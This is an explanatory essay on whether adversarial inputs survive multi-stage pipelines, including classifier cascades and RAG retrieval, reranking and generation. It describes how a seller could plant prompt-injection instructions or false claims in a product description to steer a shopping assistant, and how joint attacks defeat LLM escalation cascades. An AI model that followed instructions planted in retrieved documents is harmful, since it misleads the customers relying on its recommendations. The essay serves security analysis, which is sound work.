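# Whether Attacks Can Survive Earlier Filtering Stages: Classifier Cascades and Retrieval Pipelines

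## The pipelines and the question

Many machine-learning systems pass an input through several models in a row, called stages. Each stage decides whether, or in what position, the input goes on to the next one. Attackers build inputs that make such a system give a wrong answer, or an answer they chose in advance. Researchers often test these inputs by giving them directly to the last stage, but in real use the inputs must first get through the earlier stages.

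An online shop might have an assistant that recommends products. When a customer asks for a quiet blender, the system searches the whole catalogue and returns the ten products whose descriptions best match the request. A language model ranks those ten by relevance. The top five go to a language model that writes a reply recommending three. One seller, whose blender usually comes in around tenth, has edited its description to get it recommended. The numbers ten, five and three come from the test pipeline in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses product-search data from Amazon.

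The seller's edit can fail at three stages. The new text may match "quiet blender" less well, so that the product drops out of the first ten and never reaches the later models. If it stays in the ten, the ranking model may place it sixth or lower, and it never reaches the model that writes the reply. If the product does reach that model, the reply may still recommend three other blenders.

Yin and colleagues measure each of these separately. An injected document is one that an attacker has added to the collection or edited within it. Retrieval survival is the share of injected documents that reach the first ten, and reranking exposure is the share that reach the five the last model reads. Generation success means the product's title appears in the reply. Each depends on the one before, so a blender that misses the first ten fails at all three. A frozen-context evaluation puts the edited description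 directly in the last model's input, which assumes it has already passed retrieval and reranking, while an end-to-end evaluation runs the whole pipeline.

Sellers have reason to try this. Amazon says that its shopping assistant, which it called Rufus until May 2026 and now calls Alexa for Shopping, draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews and outside publications. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) cites an Amazon executive as saying that more than 300 million customers used it in 2025. Amazon also says that customers who use the assistant while shopping are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. This suggests that the people reading its recommendations are worth reaching, though it doesn't show that the assistant causes the purchases, since people who ask about a blender probably already want one.

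### How the assistant finds, orders and uses text

The shop's assistant is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software looks up relevant text and puts it into a language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. This lets the model use facts that weren't in its training data, such as this week's catalogue. Small collections don't need retrieval. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advised putting the whole collection into the prompt if it was under 200,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read), or about 500 pages.

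For anything larger, developers cut the documents into chunks, usually of a few hundred tokens at most, and the system searches the chunks. A short product description may fit into one chunk, but a long web page won't, and a cut may separate an attacker's sentence from the words that made the page relevant. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, assume that the attacker doesn't know where the cuts will fall.

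The retriever is the stage that scores the whole collection against the query and returns the best matches. The older way to do this is by keywords, and the standard formula is BM25. Each word of the query has a weight, which is high if few documents contain the word. BM25 multiplies that weight by

f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and adds up the results over all the words of the query. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length in the collection; k and b are constants, which engineers commonly set near 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a word that occurs once in a description of average length counts for exactly its weight. Ten occurrences at the same length bring it to 1.96 times the weight, and no amount of repetition brings it past 2.2. Length works the other way. If the seller doubles an average description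 with text that never mentions blenders or noise, a query word that occurs once falls to 0.71 of its weight. So the edit has a price at this stage, even though nothing in BM25 looks for attacks.

Keyword scoring is good at matching exact strings. In Anthropic's example, a method that searches by meaning may answer the query "Error code TS-999" with pages about error codes in general and miss the one with that number. Keyword scoring is bad at synonyms, so a description that says "near-silent" scores nothing for the query word "quiet".

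Dense retrieval deals with synonyms by comparing meanings. A neural network called the encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) defines the similarity of a question q and a passage p as the dot product of their embeddings, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The system computes the passage embeddings in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to encode the question and find the nearest passages, which is fast even among billions. The drawback is that the encoder has to represent a whole chunk with one embedding before it sees the question. Any text the seller adds will shift that embedding, and the shift may be towards the customer's question or away from it.

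Many systems run both methods and merge the two lists. Either way, the retriever keeps the top k results, where the developer chooses k. In the shop k is ten, so the retriever drops the eleventh product even if it scores almost as well as the tenth.

The reranker then analyzes the retrieved candidates more closely and reorders them. It is too slow to run over a whole catalogue but fast enough for a shortlist. In Anthropic's tests, the retriever returned 150 chunks and the reranker kept 20.

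A common type of reranker is the cross-encoder, which takes the query and one candidate together as a single text. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) explains that it returns one relevance score for the pair. This takes more computation than encoding the two separately, but the score can reflect that a description uses the word "quiet" only about a different model. *ResRank* (2026) classifies cross-encoders as pointwise methods, which score each candidate alone. Pairwise methods compare candidates two at a time.

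Listwise methods give a language model all the candidates at once. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) reproduces a prompt that numbers the passages, states the query and asks for every number in descending order of relevance, without explanation. The model replies with a string of numbers, which the software uses to reorder the list. If the candidates don't fit into one prompt, the software has the model rank them one window at a time. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) rates listwise methods as highly sensitive to the initial order of the candidates, and pointwise methods as hardly sensitive at all. So the retriever can affect the final ranking even among the products it lets through.

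The shop uses a listwise reranker. Unlike a cross-encoder, which only produces a score, it is a general language model that receives the seller's text in the same prompt as its own instructions. Text written to steer the last model might therefore steer the reranker too, or might lead it to rank the seller's text lower.

The last stage is the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the top-ranked documents. The software sends the model these documents and the customer's question, along with a fixed set of instructions. Because the model samples its words, the same five descriptions can lead to different recommendations on different runs. Much of the security literature leaves out the middle stage. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 13 attacks, describes a typical system as a database, a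 retriever and a language model, with no reranker.

### Evasion attacks

Attacks on a model's inputs are older than RAG. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one that alters the input to a deployed model in order to change its output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers described such inputs for spam filters in 2004 and later for image classifiers, where the alteration can be too small for a person to see. NIST reserves the term "evasion attack" for models that classify or predict, and it classifies attacks through retrieved documents separately. Still, the seller is doing much the same thing by changing the text the models receive without changing the models.

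The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. If researchers count only the attempts in which the edited description reached the generator, the rate describes only the generator. End-to-end success is a share of all attempts, including those that the retriever or the reranker filtered out.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has little or none, though NIST allows for querying the model and seeing its outputs. Papers on RAG use "black-box" inconsistently. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a black-box attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, whereas the black-box attacker of Nie and colleagues can query the reranker for its scores. Black-box success rates from different papers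 may therefore be for attackers with quite different access.

An attacker without access to the target can build the attack on a surrogate, a similar model the attacker controls, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. One explanation NIST reports for transfer is that different models learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. Transfer is harder to reason about in a pipeline, because a good surrogate for the generator needn't resemble the retriever at all.

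How the attacker produces the text matters too. A gradient-based attack needs white-box access to the target or a surrogate. It computes how small changes to the input would affect the attacker's objective, then changes the input in the direction that helps. This works directly on pixels because their values vary smoothly, but text consists of separate tokens, so the attack has to swap whole tokens and check whether the result is better. The three gradient-based attacks that Yin and colleagues study each optimise about 30 tokens over 600 to 2,000 steps, and the resulting text needn't read like language.

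Alternatively, an attacker can have a second language model write the text. This model drafts an addition to the product description, checks what the target system recommends, and revises the draft. It needs only the target's outputs, and the resulting text can look like an ordinary review or an argument for the product. More simply, the attacker can use a fixed passage to tell the target model to drop its task and follow the attacker's instructions, which doesn't require access even to the target's outputs.

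In the earlier work that Yin and colleagues re-examine, the attacker uses all these methods to look for the edit that makes the generator most likely to list the target product first, given a fixed set of documents that already includes it. This objective doesn't include the retriever or the reranker. The attack is therefore single-stage, meaning that the attacker optimises it against one component, whereas a joint attack is optimised against several stages at once.

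### False facts and planted instructions

The seller could write two kinds of attack into the description. The first is a false claim, for instance that the blender came first in an independent noise test. This is knowledge poisoning, in which an injected document states something false that the generator is meant to repeat. An assistant that repeats the claim is working properly, but with bad material. The second is an instruction to the model to put this blender first whatever the customer asked. This is prompt injection. It works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, and nothing reliably marks the description as data.

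The terms overlap in practice. NIST lists the poisoning of a RAG database as a technique of indirect prompt injection. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker reaches the model through a document instead of talking to it. In older usage, "poisoning" means tampering with a model's training data, which no seller in this example does. Yin and colleagues count a glowing review that one language model has written to persuade another as prompt injection, even though it is neither a plain lie nor a command.

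Zou and colleagues distinguish poisoning from prompt injection more sharply, because attackers developed prompt injection for models that receive the text directly, and the method doesn't account for a retriever. They say the retriever must return a poisoned document for the target question, and the generator must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These two conditions can conflict. A document that merely repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but wouldn't lead the generator to the attacker's answer. A reranker adds another condition, which their two-step account of RAG doesn't include.

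### What a success at the last stage implies

Suppose researchers give the seller's description directly to the generator, and it recommends the blender in most trials. What does that result imply for a customer who types a question into the shop?

Adding a retriever and a reranker doesn't necessarily lower an attack's success rate, because both select for relevance and neither exists to catch attacks. An edit that happens to echo the customer's words might lift the blender from tenth place to third, where the generator could be more inclined to pick it than it was in the laboratory. An edit full of instructions might push it down the ranking. Measuring the success rate at the generator alone can't determine which of these will happen.

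Engineers have long run classifiers in sequence, for example a face detector followed by a model that identifies the face, and an older body of research examines whether an input built to fool the last classifier gets past the earlier ones. As in the shop, an input has no effect unless it reaches the end. However, a classifier typically judges each input on its own against a fixed threshold, while the seller's blender competes with every other blender in the catalogue for ten places and then for five. So even if this research shows when a single-stage attack fails in a pipeline of classifiers, it takes a further argument to show that the same holds for documents that a system has to retrieve, rank and use.

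## Serial filters, early exits and what the attacker wants

Engineers use "cascade" for two kinds of pipeline: one where an input has to get through every stage, and one where a single stage gives the answer and the remaining stages may never run. An attack that fails against one kind may work easily against the other, so a result about "cascades" means little unless we know which kind the researchers tested.

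### Two pipelines with one name

Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* describes a face detector that works as a serial filter, a pipeline in which an input has its effect only if every stage lets it through. A typical image has about 50,000 regions of different sizes and positions to check, and at most a few dozen contain a face. The detector runs each region through up to 38 small classifiers. The first computes one feature of the region, the second computes five, and later ones compute more. If any classifier labels the region "not a face", the detector discards it at once. Most regions are discarded so early that, on average, fewer than two classifiers run per region.

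In symbols, let sᵢ(x) be 1 if stage i accepts the input x, and 0 if it rejects it. A serial filter with n stages accepts x only if

s₁(x) = 1 and s₂(x) = 1 and … and sₙ(x) = 1.

If every stage examines the same input, their order affects the speed but not the verdict.

An early-exit cascade is a pipeline in which the first sufficiently confident stage gives the answer and later stages never run. Each stage i produces an answer fᵢ(x) and a stopping signal cᵢ(x), which is 1 if the stage is confident enough. The output is

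fₜ(x), where t is the first i with cᵢ(x) = 1, or n if no stage is confident.

Developers build early-exit cascades to save computation, with one model for the easy inputs and another that needs more compute for the rest. The order of the models matters in these cascades because it determines which model's answer is used.

The face detector also stops early for most regions, but only to reject them. It accepts a region only if the region passes all 38 stages. An early-exit cascade can stop early with any answer, including the one the attacker wants.

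*Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems* (Marcialis, Mastinu and Roli, 2024) describes an early-exit cascade, despite the word "serial" in its title. The identity check starts with one biometric, such as a fingerprint. The system accepts the person if the match score is above an upper threshold, rejects them if it is below a lower one, and asks for a second biometric, such as the face, only if the score falls in between. The design sets the upper threshold high enough that no impostor should pass on the first biometric alone, so impostors should have to pass both checks, as in a serial filter. But the threshold comes from the scores of ordinary impostors, and a good forgery might score higher than any of them. Roli, Fumera and Marcialis (2012), in *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks*, tested real forgeries of faces and fingerprints and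 found that forging a single trait could defeat both the serial design and one that always combines both traits.

### Hiding and impersonating

The difficulty of attacking a pipeline also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a camera system has two stages. The first accepts an image if it shows a live face, and the second accepts it if the face matches Anna's. Anna wants to avoid being recognised, and Ben wants the system to mistake him for Anna. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls Anna's goal dodging and Ben's impersonation, though it defines both for a single recognition model.

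| Live face? | Matches Anna? | System's result | Anna hides | Ben passes as Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | match | fails | succeeds |
| accept | reject | no match | succeeds | fails |
| reject | accept | no match | succeeds | fails |
| reject | reject | no match | succeeds | fails |

In the last two rows the second stage wouldn't run, so its entry is the verdict it would have given. Anna succeeds if s₁ = 0 or s₂ = 0, while Ben succeeds only if s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1. If a third stage were added, Anna could also succeed with s₃ = 0, and Ben would also need s₃ = 1.

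The rows aren't equally likely, so the table doesn't mean that Anna succeeds three times out of four. Ben has a live face and would normally pass the first stage without trying, but a mask of Anna's face, which might get him through the second stage, could make him fail the first. *UiAs* (2026), which proposes a liveness check based on radio and sound waves, assumes an attacker in Ben's position, who has a realistic 3D mask and must both pass the liveness check and match the target. Ben would still have to pass both checks if the system ran both on every image instead of one after the other. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) points out that running the stages in sequence also prevents an attacker rejected by the first stage from reaching the later ones.

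The same difference applies to the 38-stage face detector. To hide a face, an attacker needs only one stage to reject each region that frames it, and researchers have done this by altering photographs. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) has the opposite goal, to make the detector find a face where people see none. The attack changes an image in small random steps and undoes any step after which the detector no longer finds a face, so the finished images pass every stage. But the detector no longer accepted the images when they were shown on a tablet and filmed with a webcam. Rejection by a single stage is enough to cause this, and the experiment doesn't establish how many stages rejected the filmed images.

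An attacker who wants a wrong answer from a two-stage early-exit cascade needs only one stage to be wrong. Either the first stage is confident and wrong, or it isn't confident and the second stage is wrong. An attacker who only wants to waste the operator's money needs the first stage to lack confidence, whatever either stage answers. With more stages, every early stage has to pass the input on, so the cascade is as demanding for this attacker as a serial filter.

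Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, showed how much this choice of goal matters. They attacked image classifiers that can stop at intermediate layers, and scored how well each network used its early exits, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (most images leave very early). A standard attack on all the exits of one network cut its accuracy from 87% to 1% but raised its early-exit score from 0.52 to 0.82, so the network gave wrong answers sooner. They then changed the objective to push every exit's output towards equal probabilities for all classes, which left no exit confident. This removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. When a device ran the first layers and a remote server ran the rest, responses took 1.5 to 5 times as long.

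Attackers can pursue either goal against related designs too. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that raise costs or lower quality in systems that choose one language model per query. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks on systems that learn when to hand an input to another decision-maker.

### When true certificates give a false guarantee

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest result on the security of early exits. It studies classifiers that come with a robustness certificate, a proof that no small change to the input can change the label. Formally, a classifier F is locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certifier is sound if it issues certificates only where this is true, even if it withholds some where the classifier is robust.

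The cascade runs several such classifiers in a fixed order and exits early at the first one that has a certificate for the input, so certification serves as the confidence test. It returns that classifier's label and reports the certificate as covering the whole cascade. If no classifier has a certificate, it returns the last one's label without a certificate.

Mangal and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.8 that a cascade can fail even if every certifier is sound. Their counterexample needs only two models and two points. Here is an example that fits their construction, with inputs on a line and ε = 1. Model 1 outputs "7" for every point above −0.5 and "1" below it. Model 2 outputs "1" for every point below 1.5 and "7" above it. A model's output at a point is certified if the model's boundary is more than 1 away from that point.

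| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | "7", no certificate | "1", certificate | "1", certificate |
| x′ = 1 | "7", certificate | "1", no certificate | "7", certificate |

At 0, the cascade certifies that no change of up to 1 can alter the label "1", but moving the input to 1 changes the label to "7". Both models' certificates are true, and neither model's own label changes between the two points. The cascade's label changes because it comes from a different model. At 0, model 1 has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to model 2, while at 1, model 1 has a certificate and the cascade stops there.

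The attack built on this proof searches for a change δ of size at most ε that hands the decision to a model with a different label. For a chosen model i, the attacker maximises

[model i has a certificate at x + δ] + Σ over k < i of [model k has no certificate at x + δ],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The attacker tries this only for models that already give x a label other than the cascade's. A model that agrees with the cascade at x can't have a true certificate for another label so close by. The last model is an exception, because it answers by default. There the attacker needs every earlier model to lack a certificate and the last one to give a wrong label, certified or not.

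Computing certificates at every step is slow, so the researchers mostly used a faster substitute. They raised the chosen model's score for its own label and pushed the earlier models' outputs towards equal probabilities. Hong and colleagues had used the same technique to keep a network from stopping early.

Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades of two to seven models. On handwritten digits, one cascade gave a correct, certified label for 96.33% of the test images (the abstract gives 97%). Under attack, its accuracy was 11.17%. For another digit cascade, the attack found an adversarial input for 88.87% of the images with correct, certified labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack succeeded on only 2.7% to 17.7% of such images.

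The paper also reports that the cascades' accuracy under attack was "almost always" lower than the accuracy the best single model could guarantee, but its results table shows this in only seven of fifteen configurations, all of them on digits. In those seven, adding models made the system less robust than using one. The other eight are inconclusive, since a stronger attack might have lowered the cascade's accuracy further.

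As an alternative, they propose a weighted vote that issues a certificate only if the certified votes for the winning label outnumber the certified votes for any other label plus all the uncertified votes. They prove this rule is sound. In most of their tests, though, the learned weights gave nearly all the votes to one model, so the vote could guarantee no more than that model alone.

### Language models that escalate hard questions

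Early exits have since become a way to save money on language models. A cheap model answers first, then a decision module, usually another small language model, uses the question and answer to decide whether to return the answer or pass the question to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT, which introduced this design for large language models, reported savings of up to 98.3% compared with always using one strong model.

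Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attack such cascades by adding text to the user's question. They argue that targeting one component isn't enough. If the attack only makes the cheap model answer wrongly, the decision module may detect the error and escalate the question. If it targets only the decision module, a good answer from the cheap model may still end the process early.

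The attacker alternates between the cheap model and the decision module, in each round first adding text that makes the cheap model more likely to be wrong, then text that makes the decision module more likely to escalate. The second addition could accidentally correct the cheap model's answer, so the attacker prefers additions that leave the model's answers unchanged. If there are none, the attacker looks for additions that at least keep the wrong answers wrong, and ignores the answers only if that fails too.

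The attacker tries to escalate a share p of the questions that the cheap model already gets wrong and lets the rest stop there. At p = 0, the wrong answers go straight to the user, which is best for reducing accuracy. At p = 1, everything goes to the expensive model, which is best for raising costs. The following results are for a set of news headlines that the cascade had to classify.

| Setting | Correct answers | Average token cost |
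|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.0% | 13.43 |
| p = 0 | 23.0% | 7.26 |
| p = 0.2 | 41.0% | 14.62 |
| p = 0.6 | 50.0% | 18.34 |
| p = 1 | 63.0% | 22.45 |

The attack that reduced accuracy most also nearly halved the cost, because the expensive model hardly ran. With intermediate settings, an attacker can lower accuracy and raise cost at once, but each by less. The largest effects Sun and colleagues report, an 84.6% drop in accuracy and a 148.9% rise in token cost, also come from opposite settings, p = 0 and p = 1. These are relative changes, so a fall from 78% to 21%, for example, counts as a 73.1% drop.

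That example comes from a cascade whose models were also tested separately. With the added text, the cheap model answered 16% of the questions correctly and the expensive one 63%, but the cascade answered only 21%. The expensive model could still have answered most of the questions, but the attack kept them from reaching it. The decision module's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18%.

Sun and colleagues also offer a general explanation. The difference between the cascade's error rate and that of its last model used alone is

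Σ over i < n of P(exit at i) × [P(fᵢ wrong | exit at i) − P(fₙ wrong | exit at i)].

A cascade is therefore worse than its last model if the earlier models do worse than that model on the questions they answer. An attacker can widen the gap by making more questions stop early or by making the early answers worse. The paper calls it a mild assumption that the last model is at least as good on every group of questions, but this failed in the cascade just described, which scored 78% before the attack while its last model scored 76% alone. So early exits don't always reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, even though they lowered it a great deal in this cascade under attack.

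The joint attack did better than attacks on either component alone. Randomly chosen text also noticeably reduced accuracy and raised costs, so some of the damage didn't depend on optimisation. The attacker didn't need access to the target, since text optimised on cascades of open models reduced the accuracy of a cascade of commercial models from 93.5% to 76%.

### Which kind the shop's pipeline is

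The shop's pipeline is a serial filter for the seller's edited description, because the retriever, the reranker and the generator all have to accept the blender. The retriever can't recommend the blender to the customer, so even a very high retriever score only gets the description to the reranker.

This is why the early-exit results don't transfer directly. Mangal and colleagues succeed by changing which model answers, and Sun and colleagues reduce accuracy most by making a weak model answer before a strong one can. The seller can do neither, because only the generator writes to the customer. High success rates against early-exit cascades are no evidence that an injected document would get through retrieval and reranking. Like Ben, the seller needs several stages to accept the same input, so the relevant experiments are those in which the attacker faces that requirement.

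A seller who wanted a rival's blender left out of the reply would be closer to Anna's position, since the blender would only have to drop out at any one stage. But the seller can't edit the rival's description the way Anna can change her own appearance, and would have to crowd it out with other documents.

An early exit could still occur inside one of the shop's stages. The shop might save money by having a cheap model write the replies and escalate only the difficult ones. The seller's description would still have to pass the retriever and the reranker, but after that it might only have to mislead the cheap model and its decision module. Sun and colleagues didn't test this case, because they added their text to the user's question, which the seller doesn't control.

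## How pass rates combine across stages

Suppose the seller makes 1,000 attempts, each with a differently edited description. The retriever returns the blender among its ten products in 600 of them, the reranker puts it in the top five in 240 of those, and the generator recommends it in 60 of those. End-to-end success is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Multiplying the conditional pass rates gives the same figure, where a conditional pass rate is the share of inputs that pass a stage among those that reached it:

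600/1,000 × 240/600 × 60/240 = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06.

In general, for three stages,

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every serial filter without any assumption about the stages, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. But it's easy to use the wrong rates. Reranking exposure, for example, is a share of all attempts (here 24%), so it already includes the losses at retrieval, and multiplying it by retrieval survival would count them twice.

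*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) multiplies the pass rates of individual stages to plan a face detector. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-face regions will together pass about 90% of faces and about six in a million non-face regions. The paper measures each stage's rate on "the examples that get through to it". *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) multiplies true and false positive rates in the same way for a cascade that detects adversarial images, but doesn't specify which inputs each stage's rate refers to. This matters because a stage's rate on the inputs that reach it can be very different from its rate on all inputs.

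### Multiplying rates measured separately

Researchers often don't have the conditional rates. One group may test a retriever, while another tests a generator in a frozen-context evaluation. The generator's rate then covers all the descriptions, including those the retriever would never have returned. Multiplying the two groups' rates gives P(1) × P(2), which is the end-to-end rate only if the stages are statistically independent. This means that P(2 given 1) = P(2), so the generator acts on descriptions that get past the retriever at the same rate as on the full set.

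To see how wrong the product of two stages' pass rates can be, let a(x) be the probability that an input x passes the first stage, and b(x) the probability that it passes the second when sent there directly. The input x stands for everything that affects both stages, including the description, the customer's question and the rest of the catalogue. The remaining randomness, such as in the words the generator samples, is independent between the stages, so x passes both with probability a(x)b(x).

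Let E stand for the average over the tested inputs. The separately measured rates are E[a] and E[b], and the end-to-end rate is E[ab]. The covariance of a and b is the average product of their deviations from their own means:

Cov(a,b) = E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])] = E[ab] − E[a]E[b].

Rearranging this gives the correction:

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b).

The plain product underestimates the combined pass rate if inputs that do well at one stage tend to do well at the other (positive covariance), and overestimates it if they tend to do badly at the other (negative covariance).

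This invented example leaves out the reranker, so the shop has only a retriever and a generator. Of 1,000 edited descriptions, 500 are "echoes", which mostly repeat the customer's words, and 500 are "pitches", which mostly argue to the language model that it should recommend the blender. The retriever returns 90% of the echoes and 10% of the pitches, or 50% overall. The table compares three possible generators, each of which would recommend the blender for 50% of the descriptions if it received all 1,000 directly.

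| Covariance | Recommends echoes | Recommends pitches | Descriptions that pass both stages | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.16 | 90% | 10% | 405 + 5 = 410 | 41% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 225 + 25 = 250 | 25% |
| −0.16 | 10% | 90% | 45 + 45 = 90 | 9% |

Calculating from the two averages alone gives 25% in every case. This is right for the generator that treats echoes and pitches alike, far too low for the one that prefers echoes, as the retriever does, and far too high for the one that prefers pitches. Either preference seems possible in a real shop. A generator might favour descriptions that match the request, but Zou and colleagues point out that poisoned text that is easy to retrieve may not affect the generator.

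If two stages have average pass rates p and q, the end-to-end rate can be anywhere from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. For two stages that each pass 90% of attacks, the range is 80% to 90%, so the product, 81%, is too low by at most a factor of about 1.1. For two stages that each pass 5%, the range is 0% to 5%, so the product, 0.25%, could be too low by a factor of twenty. Multiplication is therefore least reliable for strong defences, where people most want to claim a tiny combined failure rate.

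### The second stage sees a selected sample

The covariance matters because the retriever changes the mix of descriptions. Echoes are half of what the seller wrote, but they are 450 of the 500 descriptions that the generator gets to read. Dividing the corrected equation by E[a] gives the generator's conditional pass rate:

P(2 given 1) = E[b] + Cov(a,b) / E[a].

This is 82%, 50% and 18% for the three generators in the table, although all three have a 50% rate on the full set.

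In Viola and Jones's face detector, the non-face regions that get past the first stage look more like faces than typical ones do, so the second stage has a harder task than the first. Viola and Jones therefore trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. Even so, later stages have higher false positive rates at the same detection rate.

A conditional pass rate is therefore also specific to one pipeline. If the shop switched to a retriever that returned more pitches, the generator's conditional pass rate would change even if the generator stayed the same. Multiplying a rate measured behind one retriever by another retriever's survival rate can therefore give the wrong result. A later section uses published figures for retrieval pipelines to examine how large that error is in practice.

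### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers of safety-critical software had met the same problem by the 1980s. To guard against programming mistakes, they had several teams write the same program without talking to each other, hoping the versions would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each failed once in a thousand runs would both fail on the same run only once in a million.

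Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development doesn't guarantee this. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula with the same function in both places. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This is true even if the teams didn't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

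Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give a worked example in *Modelling software design diversity*. On 99% of inputs, no program fails, while the remaining 1% includes inputs on which up to 70% of programs fail. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.0034% of the time, but the actual rate is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher. Eckhardt and Lee also used an invented distribution of difficulty to estimate how many versions a majority-vote system would need to fail less than once in a billion times. They estimated five versions assuming independence and seventeen under their model.

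John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and, as Littlewood and colleagues recount, found overwhelming evidence that the versions tended to fail on the same cases rather than independently. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so the covariance can't be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The covariance can then be negative, so in theory two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues report that the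 correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in data from another experiment, which they call rather contrived.

The extended model seems closer to the shop, whose retriever and generator do quite different jobs. But in that model the covariance can be positive or negative, so knowing that two stages work differently isn't enough to determine whether the product of their pass rates overestimates or underestimates the combined pass rate.

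*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this theory to network intrusion detection. With two detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, an attack has to get past both, as in a serial filter. The probability that both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss probabilities across possible attacks. The best pair may therefore include a weaker detector that catches attacks the other one misses.

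They recommend measuring each detector separately for each category of attack. If at least one detector's miss rate hardly varies within a category, the covariance there is close to zero and multiplication is valid. In the invented example, using separate rates for echoes and pitches gives the correct answer for the generator that prefers echoes, ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Even if the rates vary within a category, the share of attacks that get past both stages can't exceed the smaller of the two stages' miss rates, so the upper limits for the three generators in the table are 50%, 30% and 10%. All of this requires the researchers to have chosen categories that affect the stages' miss rates.

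### A gate in front of voice authentication

Systems that recognise customers by voice often have a serial filter of this kind. A detector tries to catch recorded or synthetic speech, and a speaker verification system checks whether the voice is the customer's. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) treats the detector as a gate in front of the verifier and calculates the average penalty for the whole system's errors.

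There are three kinds of costly error. The system may turn away the real customer, at either stage. It may accept an ordinary impostor who makes no effort to imitate the customer. Or it may accept a spoof, which happens only if both stages accept it. Each error's cost is weighted by how often the operator expects that kind of speaker. The contribution from spoofing is

cost of accepting a spoof × expected share of spoofs × share of spoofs the gate accepts × share of spoofs the verifier accepts.

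Multiplying the last two factors requires the gate's errors and the verifier's errors to be independent, which Kinnunen and colleagues explicitly assume. They defend this assumption by noting that the two systems do different tasks, may come from different teams, and typically use different acoustic features and classifiers. They acknowledge that the errors will be somewhat dependent when both systems run on the same recordings. They make the assumption mainly because it allows separate organisations to measure the two systems on separate data.

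That is a reasonable way to run a research competition, but it is weak evidence about security. Eckhardt and Lee showed that developing components separately is not enough to make their failures independent. The difference between the two stages' tasks is a better argument for independence, but it only suggests that the covariance is small. A very good voice clone might sound both more human and more like the customer, which would make it more likely to pass both stages. If the gate accepts 5% of spoofs and the verifier accepts 40%, multiplying the rates gives 2%, but the true figure could be anything up to 5%. Independence is even harder to assume for attacks built to pass both stages, which the next section covers.

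### Which errors the combining rule reduces

Running two detectors in a row may or may not make an attack harder, depending on whether the system rejects an input when either detector flags it or only when both do.

*HAWKEYE* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) uses the second rule in an early detector of adversarial images. The detector compares a classifier's output for an image with its output for a coarser copy, in which rounding the brightness values has removed small alterations. A large or unusual difference suggests an attack. Koo and colleagues trained several detectors with different amounts of rounding and combined two of them so that the system flags an image only if both agree.

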